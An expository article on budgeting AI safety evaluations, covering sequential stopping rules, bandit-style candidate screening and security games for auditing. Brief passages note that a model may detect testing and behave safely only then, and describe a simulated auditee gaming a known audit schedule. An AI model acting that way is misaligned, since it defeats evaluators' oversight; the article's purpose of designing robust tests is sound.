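Tests may also share a fixed cost, such as getting access to the model or assembling a team of experts. In the example with costs of 1, 10 and 100, suppose every session adds 5. With three separate sessions, the question set now has the highest ratio (6/0.01, or 600) and goes last, and the average cost is 101.4. Running the question set and the attack exercise together, and the long tasks only if the candidate passes both, costs 99.2 on average. Running all three together costs 116. Ünlüyurt describes methods for finding good batches, including one that can get as close to the optimum as the user likes but needs more computing time to get closer.

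When each test has its own capacity limit, using more than one order can increase the number of items tested. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) covers a stream of items passing through testing stations with daily limits. In its example, one station handles one item a day and has a pass rate of half, while the other handles two a day and has a pass rate of a quarter. If every item follows the same route, the stations can process at most two items a day. Sending a quarter of the items to the slower station first, and the rest to the faster one first, raises the total to about 2.3. A developer with many checkpoints, a few virologists and a rate-limited connection to the model is in a similar position, and no single order of tests would make full use of both the virologists and the connection.

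### How many trials it takes to find a rare failure

Reducing false passes takes more trials or better ones. If a hazard appears with probability p in each trial, n independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the hazard never appears, the trials rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 0.05. At that cutoff, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the highest p compatible with that result is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

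After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the candidate has a 95% chance of being safe, which would also depend on how likely it was to be safe before the test. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

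Cutting the chance of missing a hazard tenfold takes far fewer extra trials than testing for a hazard that is ten times rarer. If a hazard occurs in 1% of trials, a tester needs 299 trials to have at most a 5% chance of missing it, and 528 to reduce that chance to 0.5%. If the hazard occurs in 0.1% of trials, the tester needs 2,995 to have at most a 5% chance of missing it.

All of this assumes independent trials with the same p, and language models can violate both assumptions. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how many attempts it takes to draw an unsafe response from a given prompt, and notes that a model's outputs are not always independent. The choice of prompts also matters, because p can vary between them. Suppose one prompt in 100 always produces a dangerous answer and the rest never do. Trying 300 randomly chosen prompts once each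 misses the problem 5% of the time, while trying one random prompt 300 times misses it 99% of the time. Either miss would be reported as 300 clean trials. The formula also cannot account for a model that detects the test and gives only safe answers during it.

### Splitting trials between hazards

A tester who is looking for two hazards has to divide the trials between them. Give each hazard a weight w, equal to the probability that the candidate has it multiplied by the harm if the tests miss it. The expected harm is

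w₁ × (1 − p₁)^n₁ + w₂ × (1 − p₂)^n₂

One more trial for a hazard lowers its term by w × p × (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as the hazard gets more trials. If this gain is larger for one hazard than for the other, moving a trial to it from the other reduces the total harm. The best split therefore makes the two gains as nearly equal as whole numbers of trials allow.

The table covers two hazards that are equally harmful and equally likely to be present. The frequent one appears in 5% of trials and the rare one in 1%. For several budgets, the table shows the best split and how many of the two hazards the tester should expect to miss if the candidate has both.

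| Total trials | For the frequent hazard | For the rare hazard | Expected misses, best split | Expected misses, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 0 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 43 | 57 | 0.674 | 0.682 |
| 400 | 92 | 308 | 0.054 | 0.134 |
| 1,000 | 190 | 810 | 0.00035 | 0.0066 |

With a very small budget, the tester should look only for the frequent hazard, because a few trials would almost certainly miss the rare one. With a large budget, most of the trials should go to the rare hazard. An even split is nearly as good as the best split at around 100 trials, but at 400 it results in two and a half times as many misses as the best split.

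The weights have only a modest effect on the best split. If the rare hazard were ten times as harmful, the best split of 400 trials would move from 92 and 308 to 55 and 345. Nobody can measure the relative harm precisely, but a rough estimate is therefore enough.

Differences in price matter more. When prices differ, the tester should equalise the gain per dollar instead of per trial. Suppose the budget is $400, a trial for the frequent hazard costs $1, and a trial for the rare one costs $10 because it needs a long agent task. The best plan still spends $320 on the rare hazard, but this buys only 32 trials, which leaves a 72% chance of missing it. Even spending the full $400 on the rare hazard would leave a chance of about 67%.

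The same mathematics underlies search theory, which the US Navy developed in the Second World War to find submarines and the US Coast Guard uses to plan rescues. Hong (2026) sets out the general theorem in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*. A searcher assigns each cell of a map a probability of holding the target, and can compute how much a little more effort in that cell would raise the chance of finding it. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains that the best plan starts with the cells where this return is highest and gradually accepts lower returns. The same rule splits trials among hazards if each hazard is treated as a cell and its weight as the probability that the cell holds the target.

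Hong's main warning is that the plan maximises the chance of success according to those beliefs, which may differ from the true chance. In one of Hong's examples, the target is in one of two cells, and y units of effort in the right cell find it with probability 1 − e^(−y). A searcher who is 90% sure of the first cell should spend all of the first 2.2 units of effort there. If the target is in the other cell, that effort has no chance of finding it, while an even split would have had a two-in-three chance. Hong also proves that no plan can maximise the true chance at every moment without knowing where the target is. A safety tester makes the equivalent mistake by giving a hazard a weight near zero or leaving it off the list.

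### Paying only for candidates that survive

The split so far is based on every planned trial being run. In a pipeline, a late trial is run only if the candidate has passed the earlier tests, so on average it uses less of the budget, which favours putting more trials in late tests. But an early trial may stop the candidate and save the budget that all the later tests would have used, which is a reason to put more trials early.

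The size of each effect depends on how much testing has already been done. Suppose one candidate in five is unsafe, and two gates test for the same hazard. Early trials cost $1 each, and each exposes an unsafe candidate 1% of the time. Candidates that pass go on to 50 late trials at $10 each. After 100 early trials, 87% of candidates reach the late gate, so adding a late trial costs $8.73 on average instead of $10, a 13% discount. Adding an early trial costs $1 but saves an average of 37 cents in late testing, a 37% discount. After 300 early trials, few unsafe candidates are left to catch, so the discount on another early trial falls to 5%, while the discount on a late trial rises to 19%.

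Late trials use less of the budget on average because some candidates never reach the late gate. This is a reason to favour them only because both gates test for the same hazard. If the late gate tested for something unrelated, its trials would also do less good on average, for the same reason, and the two reductions would cancel out. Klumpp and Konrad found a similar cancellation in contests, where the last battle matters most but may never take place.

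A tester plans 300 identical trials, each with a 1% chance of exposing an unsafe candidate, and can pause once to check the results and stop if there has been a failure. A later pause is more likely to reveal a failure but leaves fewer trials to skip. Pausing after 107 trials minimizes the average number of trials. If half of all candidates are unsafe, this pause reduces the average from 300 to 236 without changing the chance that an unsafe candidate passes. If only 1% are unsafe, the best time to pause is the same, but it saves barely more than one trial on average. Sequencing therefore matters most to testers who expect to reject many candidates.

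Both effects also require that the money saved has another use. If a tester has one candidate and any unspent budget expires on release day, stopping early saves nothing of value. The tester should then ignore the discounts and split the whole budget in whichever way misses the least, regardless of which gate comes first.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

If the tester pauses after every trial instead of only once, the average in the last example falls from 236 trials to 198. More refined stopping rules save trials on good candidates too, provided the tester can tolerate a few failures. The classic one is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for checking whether a new version of an AI agent has got worse, sets out the test for pass/fail trials.

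The tester first chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, say 1% and 5%. After each trial, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 5 (0.05/0.01), and each clean trial multiplies it by 0.96 (0.95/0.99). If the tester accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a candidate and a 5% risk of wrongly failing one, the candidate fails when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), passes when it drops to 1/19, and is tested further until then. A candidate with no failures passes after 72 trials, and one that has a third failure by trial 48 fails.

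A fixed-size test with the same two error limits needs 181 trials and rejects any candidate with five or more failures. Wald's test averages about 107 trials if the true failure rate is 1% and 64 if it is 5%, according to a standard formula that *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) gives for medical trials. The real averages are somewhat higher because the formula ignores how far a single failure can push the ratio past 19.

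Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) prove in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that, in an idealised case where evidence arrives continuously and the two error limits are equal, Wald's test reduces the average sample by between 36% and 75%. The saving grows as the tester demands more certainty. No other test with error rates as low can have a smaller average sample at either of the two named rates. Novikov and Popoca Jiménez (2021), in *Optimal Group-Sequential Tests with Groups of Random Size*, trace this result to Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz in 1948 and extend it to observations that arrive in groups, where each group can have a fixed cost as well as a cost per observation.

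The guarantee covers only the two rates that the tester named. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) compares a fixed test of 280 coin tosses with Wald's sequential test. Wald's test needs about 138 tosses on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it has the anticipated bias. If the bias is smaller than anticipated, with 55% heads, it needs about 235. Borderline candidates therefore cost the most to test, and a tester who budgets for the average may run out of money on them.

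Wald's test also saves no trials on safe candidates when the tester tolerates no failures. Ruling out a 1% rate of some catastrophic act takes 299 clean trials whether or not anyone looks at the results along the way, so testing ends early only for candidates that fail.

Stopping early is safe only with a rule designed for it. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only if the tester fixes the number of questions in advance. Suppose a tester runs 300 trials, starts again after any failure, and reports the first clean run. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1% passes a single run 5% of the time but passes at least one of ten runs about 40% of the time.

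That paper's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each trial, constructed so that with the stated probability every interval contains the true value. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys such methods, which remain valid whenever the tester stops and for whatever reason. They are based on the idea of a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate is below 1%, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 1%. If the rate is really 1% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A tester who sees the gambler's wealth reach $20 can therefore reject rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence, however many times anyone has checked.

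A gambler who stakes everything on each trial being clean reaches $20 after 299 clean trials, in line with the rule of three, but loses everything if one trial fails. A more cautious gambler, who bets as if the true failure rate were 0.2%, needs 373 clean trials but keeps a fifth of the money after a failure. About 200 more clean trials make up that loss. The cautious strategy therefore takes 74 more trials if none fail, but it lets the tester continue after a failure without discarding the earlier results.

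When several kinds of trial can help answer the same question, the tester also has to choose which to run next. *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) shows that, for small error limits, the tester should choose the mix of trials with the most expected information per unit of expected cost. Ranking trials individually isn't enough, because the trial with the best ratio may not distinguish between two of the possible answers. The total cost then grows logarithmically with the required certainty, so each tenfold cut in the error rate adds roughly the same amount.

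How much budget sequential stopping frees depends heavily on which test it is used for. In the example with failure rates of 1% and 5%, it saves about 74 trials on a good candidate. At $2 a trial, that is $148, less than the cost of one $400 attempt at a research-replication task. Saving 74 attempts at that task would free almost $30,000.

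## Screening many candidates with a fixed number of trials

In the standard screening problem, a tester has K candidates and T trials, and each trial gives a noisy score for one candidate. The tester doesn't know the candidates' true average scores, and after T trials must name the candidate with the highest true average. Researchers call this problem best-arm identification with a fixed budget, and they call the candidates "arms", after the levers on slot machines.

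The simplest plan is to split the trials evenly. With eight candidates and 240 trials, each candidate gets 30. If the best candidate succeeds at 60% of tasks and the runner-up at 50%, the runner-up will look better about 22% of the time. The number of trials needed to tell two averages apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010, *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*), so a gap of five points instead of ten would require four times as many trials for the same reliability. An even split also gives 30 trials to a candidate that succeeds at only 10% of tasks, although ten would usually be enough to rule it out.

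An *elimination algorithm* moves those wasted trials to the stronger candidates. It tests every remaining candidate, drops the worst and repeats until one is left.

### Two elimination rules

Sequential Halving comes from Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It divides the budget equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each. Eight candidates need three rounds to get down to one, so a budget of 240 gives 80 trials per round:

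1. All eight candidates get 10 trials each, and the best four stay.
2. Those four get 20 new trials each, and the best two stay.
3. The two finalists get 40 new trials each, and the better one wins.

Each finalist has had 70 trials instead of 30. If the candidates with success rates of 60% and 50% are the finalists, the chance of choosing the wrong one falls from 22% to about 12%. The 12% figure assumes the tester uses all 70 results. The original version judges each round on its new trials alone, which leaves 40 per finalist and an 18% chance of error.

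Total spending stays the same in each round, while spending per survivor doubles. In the winner-take-all contest with luck, each player spends the same amount in every round, so total spending halves each round as players drop out.

Audibert and colleagues' rule, Successive Rejects, drops one candidate at a time and keeps all earlier results. When s candidates are left, each should have had a total number of trials proportional to 1/s before the next one is dropped. With eight candidates and 240 trials, the first cut comes after 14 trials each, and the two finalists end up with 53 each. The rule therefore runs more trials per candidate than Sequential Halving before the first cut, but fewer on each finalist overall.

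How many trials elimination saves depends on how close the candidates are. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, calculate budgets that guarantee the right choice when each candidate's score gradually settles towards a final value. Suppose there are 64 candidates, and it takes N trials each to separate the best from its closest rival. An even split needs 64N trials. If the other 62 candidates are far behind, Sequential Halving needs only about 24N. If all 63 rivals are equally close, the guarantee for Sequential Halving requires about 768N, twelve times as much as an even split. These budgets may be larger than necessary, but they show that elimination helps little when all the rivals are close to the best.

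### The best times to cut

*Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (Khair and Komiyama, 2026) keeps the basic method of Successive Rejects and changes only the schedule, which sets the total number of trials each surviving candidate receives before each cut. It treats the choice of schedule as an optimisation problem.

Suppose s candidates remain, and the best is ahead of each of the others by a gap Δ. After m trials each, the best goes out only if its average is lower than *every* rival's. With normally distributed noise of variance σ², the likeliest way for this to happen is that the best candidate scores too low by (s − 1)/s of the gap and all of its rivals score too high by 1/s of it. The probability shrinks roughly in line with

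exp(−m × (s − 1)Δ² / (2sσ²))

To compare a few close rivals with many distant ones, Khair and Komiyama measure the difficulty of a problem by H, which is the sum of 1/gap² over all the rivals. Here H is (s − 1)/Δ², and substituting it into the formula gives

exp(−m × (s − 1)² / (2sσ²H))

For a given difficulty, the number of trials needed before a cut is proportional to 2s/(s − 1)², where s is the number of candidates left. This "information requirement" is 4 with two candidates left, 1.5 with three, 0.89 with four and about 0.05 with 40. Early cuts need less evidence per candidate because the best candidate ranks last only if many averages are misleading at once. Khair and Komiyama prove that equal gaps are the worst case for a given H, so the requirement also covers unequal gaps.

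In the long run, the cut with the lowest ratio of evidence to its requirement determines the error rate. The best schedule makes that ratio as high as the budget allows, which means making the ratios equal across all cuts. If they differed, the tester could improve the guarantee by moving trials from a cut with a higher ratio to the one with the lowest. The number of trials per survivor before each cut is therefore a constant multiple of 2s/(s − 1)². The constant is set so that the trials add up to the budget, counting those each dropped candidate received before its cut and the full amount for both finalists.

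With four candidates, the requirements add up to 0.89 + 1.5 + 4 + 4, or 10.39, with the last one counted once for each finalist. Each survivor should therefore have had 0.89/10.39 of the budget, or about 8.6%, before the first cut. This table compares the two schedules for 1,000 trials, ignoring small adjustments for rounding:

| Candidates left | Trials each so far, original | Trials each so far, optimised | Share of budget in this phase, original | Share of budget in this phase, optimised |
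|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 158 | 86 | 63% | 34% |
| 3 | 211 | 144 | 16% | 18% |
| 2 | 316 | 385 | 21% | 48% |

The original rule concentrates its trials heavily in the early rounds, while the optimised rule uses almost half of the budget on the final comparison. The original rule is weakest at its last elimination. With a very large number of candidates, its first elimination has about four times as much evidence as its last, relative to what each requires.

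For normally distributed scores with equal variance, Khair and Komiyama prove that no other fixed schedule of this type has a better worst-case rate than the optimised one. The rate is how fast the error probability shrinks as the budget grows, adjusted for H. They also show that the optimised schedule achieves at least 11/12 of the best worst-case rate possible for any method, including methods that choose each trial based on all earlier results. This fraction approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows, whereas for the original schedule it approaches 1/4.

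A fourfold improvement in the rate would let a tester reach the same very small error probability with about a quarter of the trials. But the improvement approaches fourfold extremely slowly as the number of candidates grows. According to the paper's formulas, it is a factor of 1.2 with four candidates, 1.9 with 40 and 2.5 with 1,000.

### When an early cut removes the best candidate

Khair and Komiyama tested both schedules on twelve simulated problems, with 10,000 repetitions of each. Ten were artificial problems with 40 candidates. The other two took their average scores from real datasets, with 31 candidates from the film-rating collection MovieLens and 80 from Open Bandit. The optimised schedule did better on nine problems after a correction for twelve comparisons. The largest proportional reduction in error rate was from 4.6% to 1.4%, and on the MovieLens problem the rate fell from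 24.9% to 18.3%. Two results were inconclusive.

On the remaining problem, the optimised schedule chose the wrong candidate 15.9% of the time, against 5.0% for the original. The best candidate had a true average of 1 and each of its 39 rivals had 0.8, with noise five times as large as that gap. The optimised schedule made its first cut after 27 trials per candidate, and the original after 53. The two finalists then got 2,023 trials each under the optimised schedule and 1,054 under the original, but the extra trials couldn't help when the schedule had already eliminated the best candidate.

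Khair and Komiyama explain the loss by saying that the first cut matters most in this problem. But even a random first cut would remove the best of 40 candidates only 2.5% of the time, so the loss must build up over many cuts. By the two formulas, the optimised schedule has fewer trials per candidate than the original at each of the first 37 cuts and overtakes it only when three candidates are left.

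This result doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns the worst case over all problems when the budget is very large. For this problem with 8,000 trials, the paper's upper limits on the error probability exceed 100% for both schedules, so they give no information about which schedule should do better.

An earlier paper shows the same tradeoff with an adjustable schedule. Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh (2016), in *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, make the number of trials per survivor proportional to 1/sᵖ, where the tester chooses p. Setting p to 1 gives Successive Rejects. With 40 candidates and 8,000 trials, the choice has these effects:

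| Value of p | Trials each before the first cut | Trials per finalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 115 | 513 |
| 1 | 53 | 1,054 |
| 2 | 6 | 2,287 |

Their error bound favours the low value when all the rivals are equally close to the best, and the high value when one rival is close and the rest are far behind. A tester choosing between neighbouring checkpoints from one training run probably has the first kind of field and should be slow to make cuts. A tester choosing between models of very different sizes may have the second kind. (The error rate counts every wrong choice equally, even when the chosen candidate is almost as good as the best.)

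The tester usually doesn't know which kind of field it is before testing starts. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere, 2023) explains that the tester can't simply learn this along the way, because the best split of the trials depends on the true averages, and any mistake in estimating those averages also distorts the split. No method is close to optimal on every problem with a fixed budget, although some are when the tester can keep going until reaching a chosen level of confidence.

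One option is to use the results to decide when to drop candidates. Wang and colleagues' method, Continuous Rejects, can drop a candidate after any trial if the observed gaps are large enough, and has a better guarantee than the original Successive Rejects. The Hoeffding race, which *BARS* (2026) uses as a comparison, is more cautious. It drops a candidate only when the top of its confidence interval is below the bottom of the leader's. This makes it unlikely to drop the best candidate by mistake, but it can take many trials. With 40 candidates, scores between 0 and 1 and a 5% error limit, the race needs 369 trials per candidate, or almost 15,000 in all, before it can drop one that trails by 0.2.

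A tester can also stop running trials on a candidate without ruling it out, as in a version of Sequential Halving included in *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026). If the finalists' scores fall as more results come in, the tester can choose a dropped candidate that now looks better. This requires no extra trials, but the choice may rest on very little evidence about that candidate.

### Ranking candidates or checking them against a bar

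A safety gate is usually meant to determine whether each candidate meets a fixed threshold, not which one is best. In *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) compare finding the top candidates to a contest and checking candidates against a threshold to an exam.

In an exam, candidates near the bar are the hardest to judge, whatever their rank. Suppose four candidates have true average safety scores of 90, 80, 72 and 60, the bar is 70, and single scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The chance of misjudging a candidate depends on its distance from the bar divided by the standard error of its average, which is 20/√n after n trials. For about a 2% chance of misjudging each candidate, the distance must be twice the standard error. This takes 4 trials for the candidate at 90, 16 each for those at 80 and 60, and 400 for the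 one at 72.

The required number of trials grows with the inverse square of a candidate's distance from the bar, so the candidate two points away needs 400 of the 436 trials. If the tester split the trials evenly, the chance of misjudging that candidate would be about 15%, while the other three would get far more trials than they needed. A search for the best candidate would be even worse for this purpose, because it would soon drop the candidate at 72 and spend most of its trials comparing 90 with 80, although both are clearly above the bar.

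The tester doesn't know the distances in advance, but Locatelli and colleagues give a simple rule, called APT, that estimates them along the way. After one trial of each candidate, the tester always chooses the candidate with the smallest value of

√n × (distance of its average from the bar + ε)

where n is its number of trials so far and ε is a tolerance. The tester accepts either verdict on a candidate whose true average is within ε of the bar. If ε is zero, a candidate with 25 trials and an average 10 points from the bar has a value of 50, while one with 100 trials and an average four points away has a value of 40. The second candidate gets the next trial, even though it has already had four times as many.

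The tester can stop APT at any time and doesn't need to know the budget or the difficulty of the problem beforehand. Locatelli and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast any method can reduce the chance of at least one mistake, even if the tester knows every candidate's distance from the bar and only has to find out which side it is on. APT's guarantee matches this limit except for constants, but for normally distributed scores with a variance of 1, the guarantee could require almost 200 times as many trials as the limit.

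Simulations suggest that APT performs much better than that. Locatelli and colleagues simulated three problems 5,000 times each, with ten candidates, 500 trials, a bar of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1. The only methods that did better than APT used information about the problem's difficulty that a real tester wouldn't have. With badly chosen settings, these methods did about as poorly as a roughly even split. APT also did better than an elimination rule that, at preset times, classifies the candidate farthest from the bar.

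A tester who uses APT still has to decide what counts as a good result. Locatelli and colleagues minimise the chance of making any mistake, while Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, minimise the expected number of mistakes. These aims can allocate trials very differently when one candidate is almost exactly on the bar. In the earlier example, a candidate at 70.1 would need 160,000 trials to bring its chance of error down to 2%. A tester who wants no mistakes has to keep testing it, while one who wants few mistakes can accept a roughly even chance of error on it and use the trials to settle other cases. Setting a tolerance deals with the same problem, because either verdict on this candidate is then acceptable.

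Under both aims, a false pass and a false rejection count as equally bad. Safety testers usually consider a false pass worse, and can allow for this by setting a stricter bar than candidates actually need to meet. Most of the trials will then go to candidates near the stricter bar.

The inverse-square rule also assumes that the noise stays about the same. When the score is the rate of a rare failure, the noise falls with the rate. Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many clean trials, as in the calculation for a single candidate, rather than a hundred times as many.

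### The best candidate that passes

Developers often want the most useful candidate among those that are safe enough. Ranking the candidates by usefulness first is risky if safety measures make a model less useful, because the unsafe candidates will tend to be near the top.

*Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) studies a version in which each candidate has several attributes. A candidate qualifies if every attribute meets a threshold, and the tester wants the qualifying candidate with the highest average. The intended applications are services and advertisements, but the attributes could also be scores on different safety tests. The paper calls a candidate "risky" if it fails at least one threshold but its average is at least as high as that of the best qualifying candidate. The tester can err by choosing a risky candidate, choosing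 a qualifying candidate that isn't the best, or rejecting the best one.

Their method, Feasibility Constrained Successive Rejects, divides the trials according to these three dangers. In their experiments, 56% of the budget is split evenly among all the attributes of the surviving candidates, to help compare averages. Another 24% follows the APT rule and goes mainly to attributes near the bar, to expose risky candidates. The last 20% is a reserve for attributes whose results are currently below the bar, so that a few unlucky trials don't eliminate a good candidate. At each cut, the method ranks a candidate by its average if all its attributes appear to pass, and by its worst attribute otherwise. When a candidate is eliminated, the survivors share what is left of its reserve.

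Mukherjee and Moharir compared the method with an even split, a two-stage method and a version of Successive Rejects that used the same ranking rule. Each of their four artificial problems had ten candidates with five attributes, and they ran each problem 2,000 times:

- **Risky rivals.** The bar was 0.5, and only one candidate qualified, with 0.7 on every attribute. The other nine scored just over 0.8 on four attributes but 0.49 on the fifth, which gave them a higher average of 0.74. The new method had its clearest advantage here. A tester who looked only at averages would choose an unqualified candidate even with unlimited trials.
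- **A narrow pass.** The best candidate scored 0.8 on four attributes and 0.51 on the fifth, while its rivals scored 0.6 on everything. The new method won by a smaller margin.
- **Everyone qualifies.** Successive Rejects did best, with the new method not far behind, because checking the bars used up trials that ranking needed.
- **A mixture of all three.** The new method won again, also by a smaller margin than with risky rivals.

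The third problem shows the price of checking safety when every candidate is safe, and in these simulations it was low.

The 20% reserve would need care at a safety gate. The method retests an attribute that appears to fail, stopping as soon as its average rises above the bar, but doesn't retest one that appears to pass. This protects safe candidates from false rejection at the risk of letting through unsafe ones just below the bar. The APT trials partly reduce this risk, and the method did well even when nine candidates were only 0.01 below the bar. But its measure of success counts choosing a safe candidate that isn't the best as the same error as choosing an unsafe one.

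Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, consider trials that each give two results, one for performance and one for a second measure that must stay below a limit. They sort the possible wrong answers into types and calculate how quickly each becomes less likely as trials accumulate. A candidate that is over the limit and performs worse than the right choice is comparatively easy to rule out, since the tester would choose it only if both sets of results were misleading. A candidate that performs better but exceeds the limit is harder to rule out, because only its results on the second measure count against it.

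Their method repeatedly draws plausible true values under which the current favourite would be the wrong choice, and prioritises the trials that would best distinguish those values from the current estimates. They prove that its error probability eventually shrinks at the fastest possible rate. This result depends on every trial measuring both usefulness and safety, which is realistic when, for example, an agent task records whether the agent succeeded and whether it broke a rule. If usefulness and safety need separate tests, the tester also has to divide the budget between them, as in Mukherjee and Moharir's problem.

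## Models in which the tested party responds to the tests

A failure rate can depend partly on the tester's plan, although the theory of testing so far treats it as independent of the plan. A sponsor who knows the plan can prepare a candidate for the domains the tester checks most. Someone who wants to misuse the released model can look for the domains the tester checked least. The candidate itself may also behave differently when it appears to be under test.

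An opponent's ability to respond can reverse the advice about where to spend. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared ways of protecting a set of sites on a limited budget. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is chance events, but should spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites if an opponent chooses where to strike.

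### A security game with two domains

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating evaluation as a Stackelberg security game. In such a game, a defender with limited resources commits to a plan for protecting several targets, and an attacker who has seen the plan picks one target. The plan can be random, so that the attacker knows how likely each target is to be protected but not which ones are. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used these games to plan patrols.

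In the version for evaluation, the targets are task domains such as coding, medicine and law, and the resources are reviewers, who may be human experts or weaker language models. The attacker can be a real person exploiting a lightly checked domain, or can represent the tester's uncertainty about where failures will occur. Kim and colleagues describe the game without solving an example, so the numbers here are illustrative.

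Suppose each release contains one serious failure, in either coding or medicine. A single review team can examine only one domain, and it always finds any failure there. A missed failure does 2 units of harm in coding and 6 in medicine. In the past, 80% of failures were in coding. A tester who relies on these rates expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units of harm from leaving coding unexamined and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 from leaving medicine unexamined, and so always sends the team to coding. An adversary who knows this and can choose the domain will choose medicine.

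Now let the tester send the team to medicine with probability c. A failure in coding gets through whenever the team is in medicine, so its expected harm is 2c. The expected harm of a failure in medicine is 6(1 − c). The adversary picks whichever is larger, and the tester can do no better than to make them equal:

2c = 6(1 − c), so c = 3/4

The adversary is then indifferent, because either choice does an expected 1.5 units of harm.

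| Plan | Expected harm if past rates hold | Expected harm if an adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Always coding | 1.2 | 6 |
| Always medicine | 1.6 | 2 |
| Medicine three times in four, at random | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The random plan does 0.3 units worse than always checking coding if there is no adversary and 4.5 units better if there is one. It is therefore the better choice if the chance of an adversary is more than one in 16.

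The same logic changes the split of trials between a frequent hazard (5% of trials) and a rare one (1%). With fixed rates, the best split of 400 trials was 92 and 308. If an adversary can choose which hazard the candidate has, the tester should instead equalise the chances of missing them. This takes about 66 and 334 trials and lowers the worse of the two chances from 4.5% to 3.5%. The difference is much larger on a small budget. With 32 trials, the best plan for fixed rates puts all of them on the frequent hazard, so an adversary who chose the rare one would be certain to escape detection. With five trials for the frequent hazard and 27 for the rare one, the chance of missing whichever hazard the adversary chooses is at most about 77%.

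All these plans depend on numbers that a tester may not have. Kim and colleagues leave open how to set the harm values so that they reflect rare disasters (tail risk), not just average error. If a missed failure in medicine really did 12 units of harm, the three-in-four plan would allow 3 units, while the best plan for that value would allow only 1.7. Estimating payoffs is also a problem in their related proposal for auditing training data, where the tester would need to know how much each corrupted sample changes a model's behaviour.

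They also have no common way to model the different kinds of mistakes that human experts, weaker models and automated tests make. Even a uniform error rate changes the answer. If the team found only 80% of the failures in the domain it examined, the tester should send it to medicine 87.5% of the time, and the expected harm would rise to 1.8. Tasks that combine several skills may not fit into any single domain, and the records of past attacks may be too sparse to show how attackers choose.

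### Checks that are hard to predict

A random plan protects the tester only while the outcome of the draw is secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, with an auditor checking four rounds chosen at random. The company overstated the figure by five percentage points except when it expected a check. When it knew which four rounds the auditor had drawn, the auditor never caught it. When the draw was private, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, whether it overstated the figure every time or tried to guess the schedule. (Two random choices of four rounds out of 12 match only once in 495 tries.)

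The simulated company followed fixed rules and did not work out its best response, so these results don't predict how real companies would behave. They show why a final gate loses value when a company knows exactly which tests it contains. The company can fix the problems those tests cover and leave the others, and spending more on the same tests won't reveal the rest.

Frequent checks also help little if each one uses too few cases. In the same simulations, the auditor allowed for sampling error of about 3 percentage points in a report based on 1,000 cases and almost 10 points in one based on 100. A five-point overstatement in the smaller report therefore passed every check. Requiring at least 500 cases solved this, but this rule would also flag honest reports about small groups.

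*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for repeated inspections and illustrates it with an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the faults in those eight. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and 69% over three. These figures assume that the auditor makes a new random choice of controls each time. If the auditor inspected the same eight every year, a fault in any of the other 12 would never be found. A tester who can run only eight tests at a gate therefore has a reason to build a larger pool and draw from it at random.

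Testers may find it hard to keep paying for checks that rarely find anything. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a "solver", which gains from misbehaving, and an auditor, which pays for each check and gains from each catch. If the auditor always checks, the solver behaves and the money spent on checks is wasted, but if the auditor stops, the solver misbehaves again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The auditor checks at a rate equal to the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the penalty for being caught, so a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4 give a rate of 25%.

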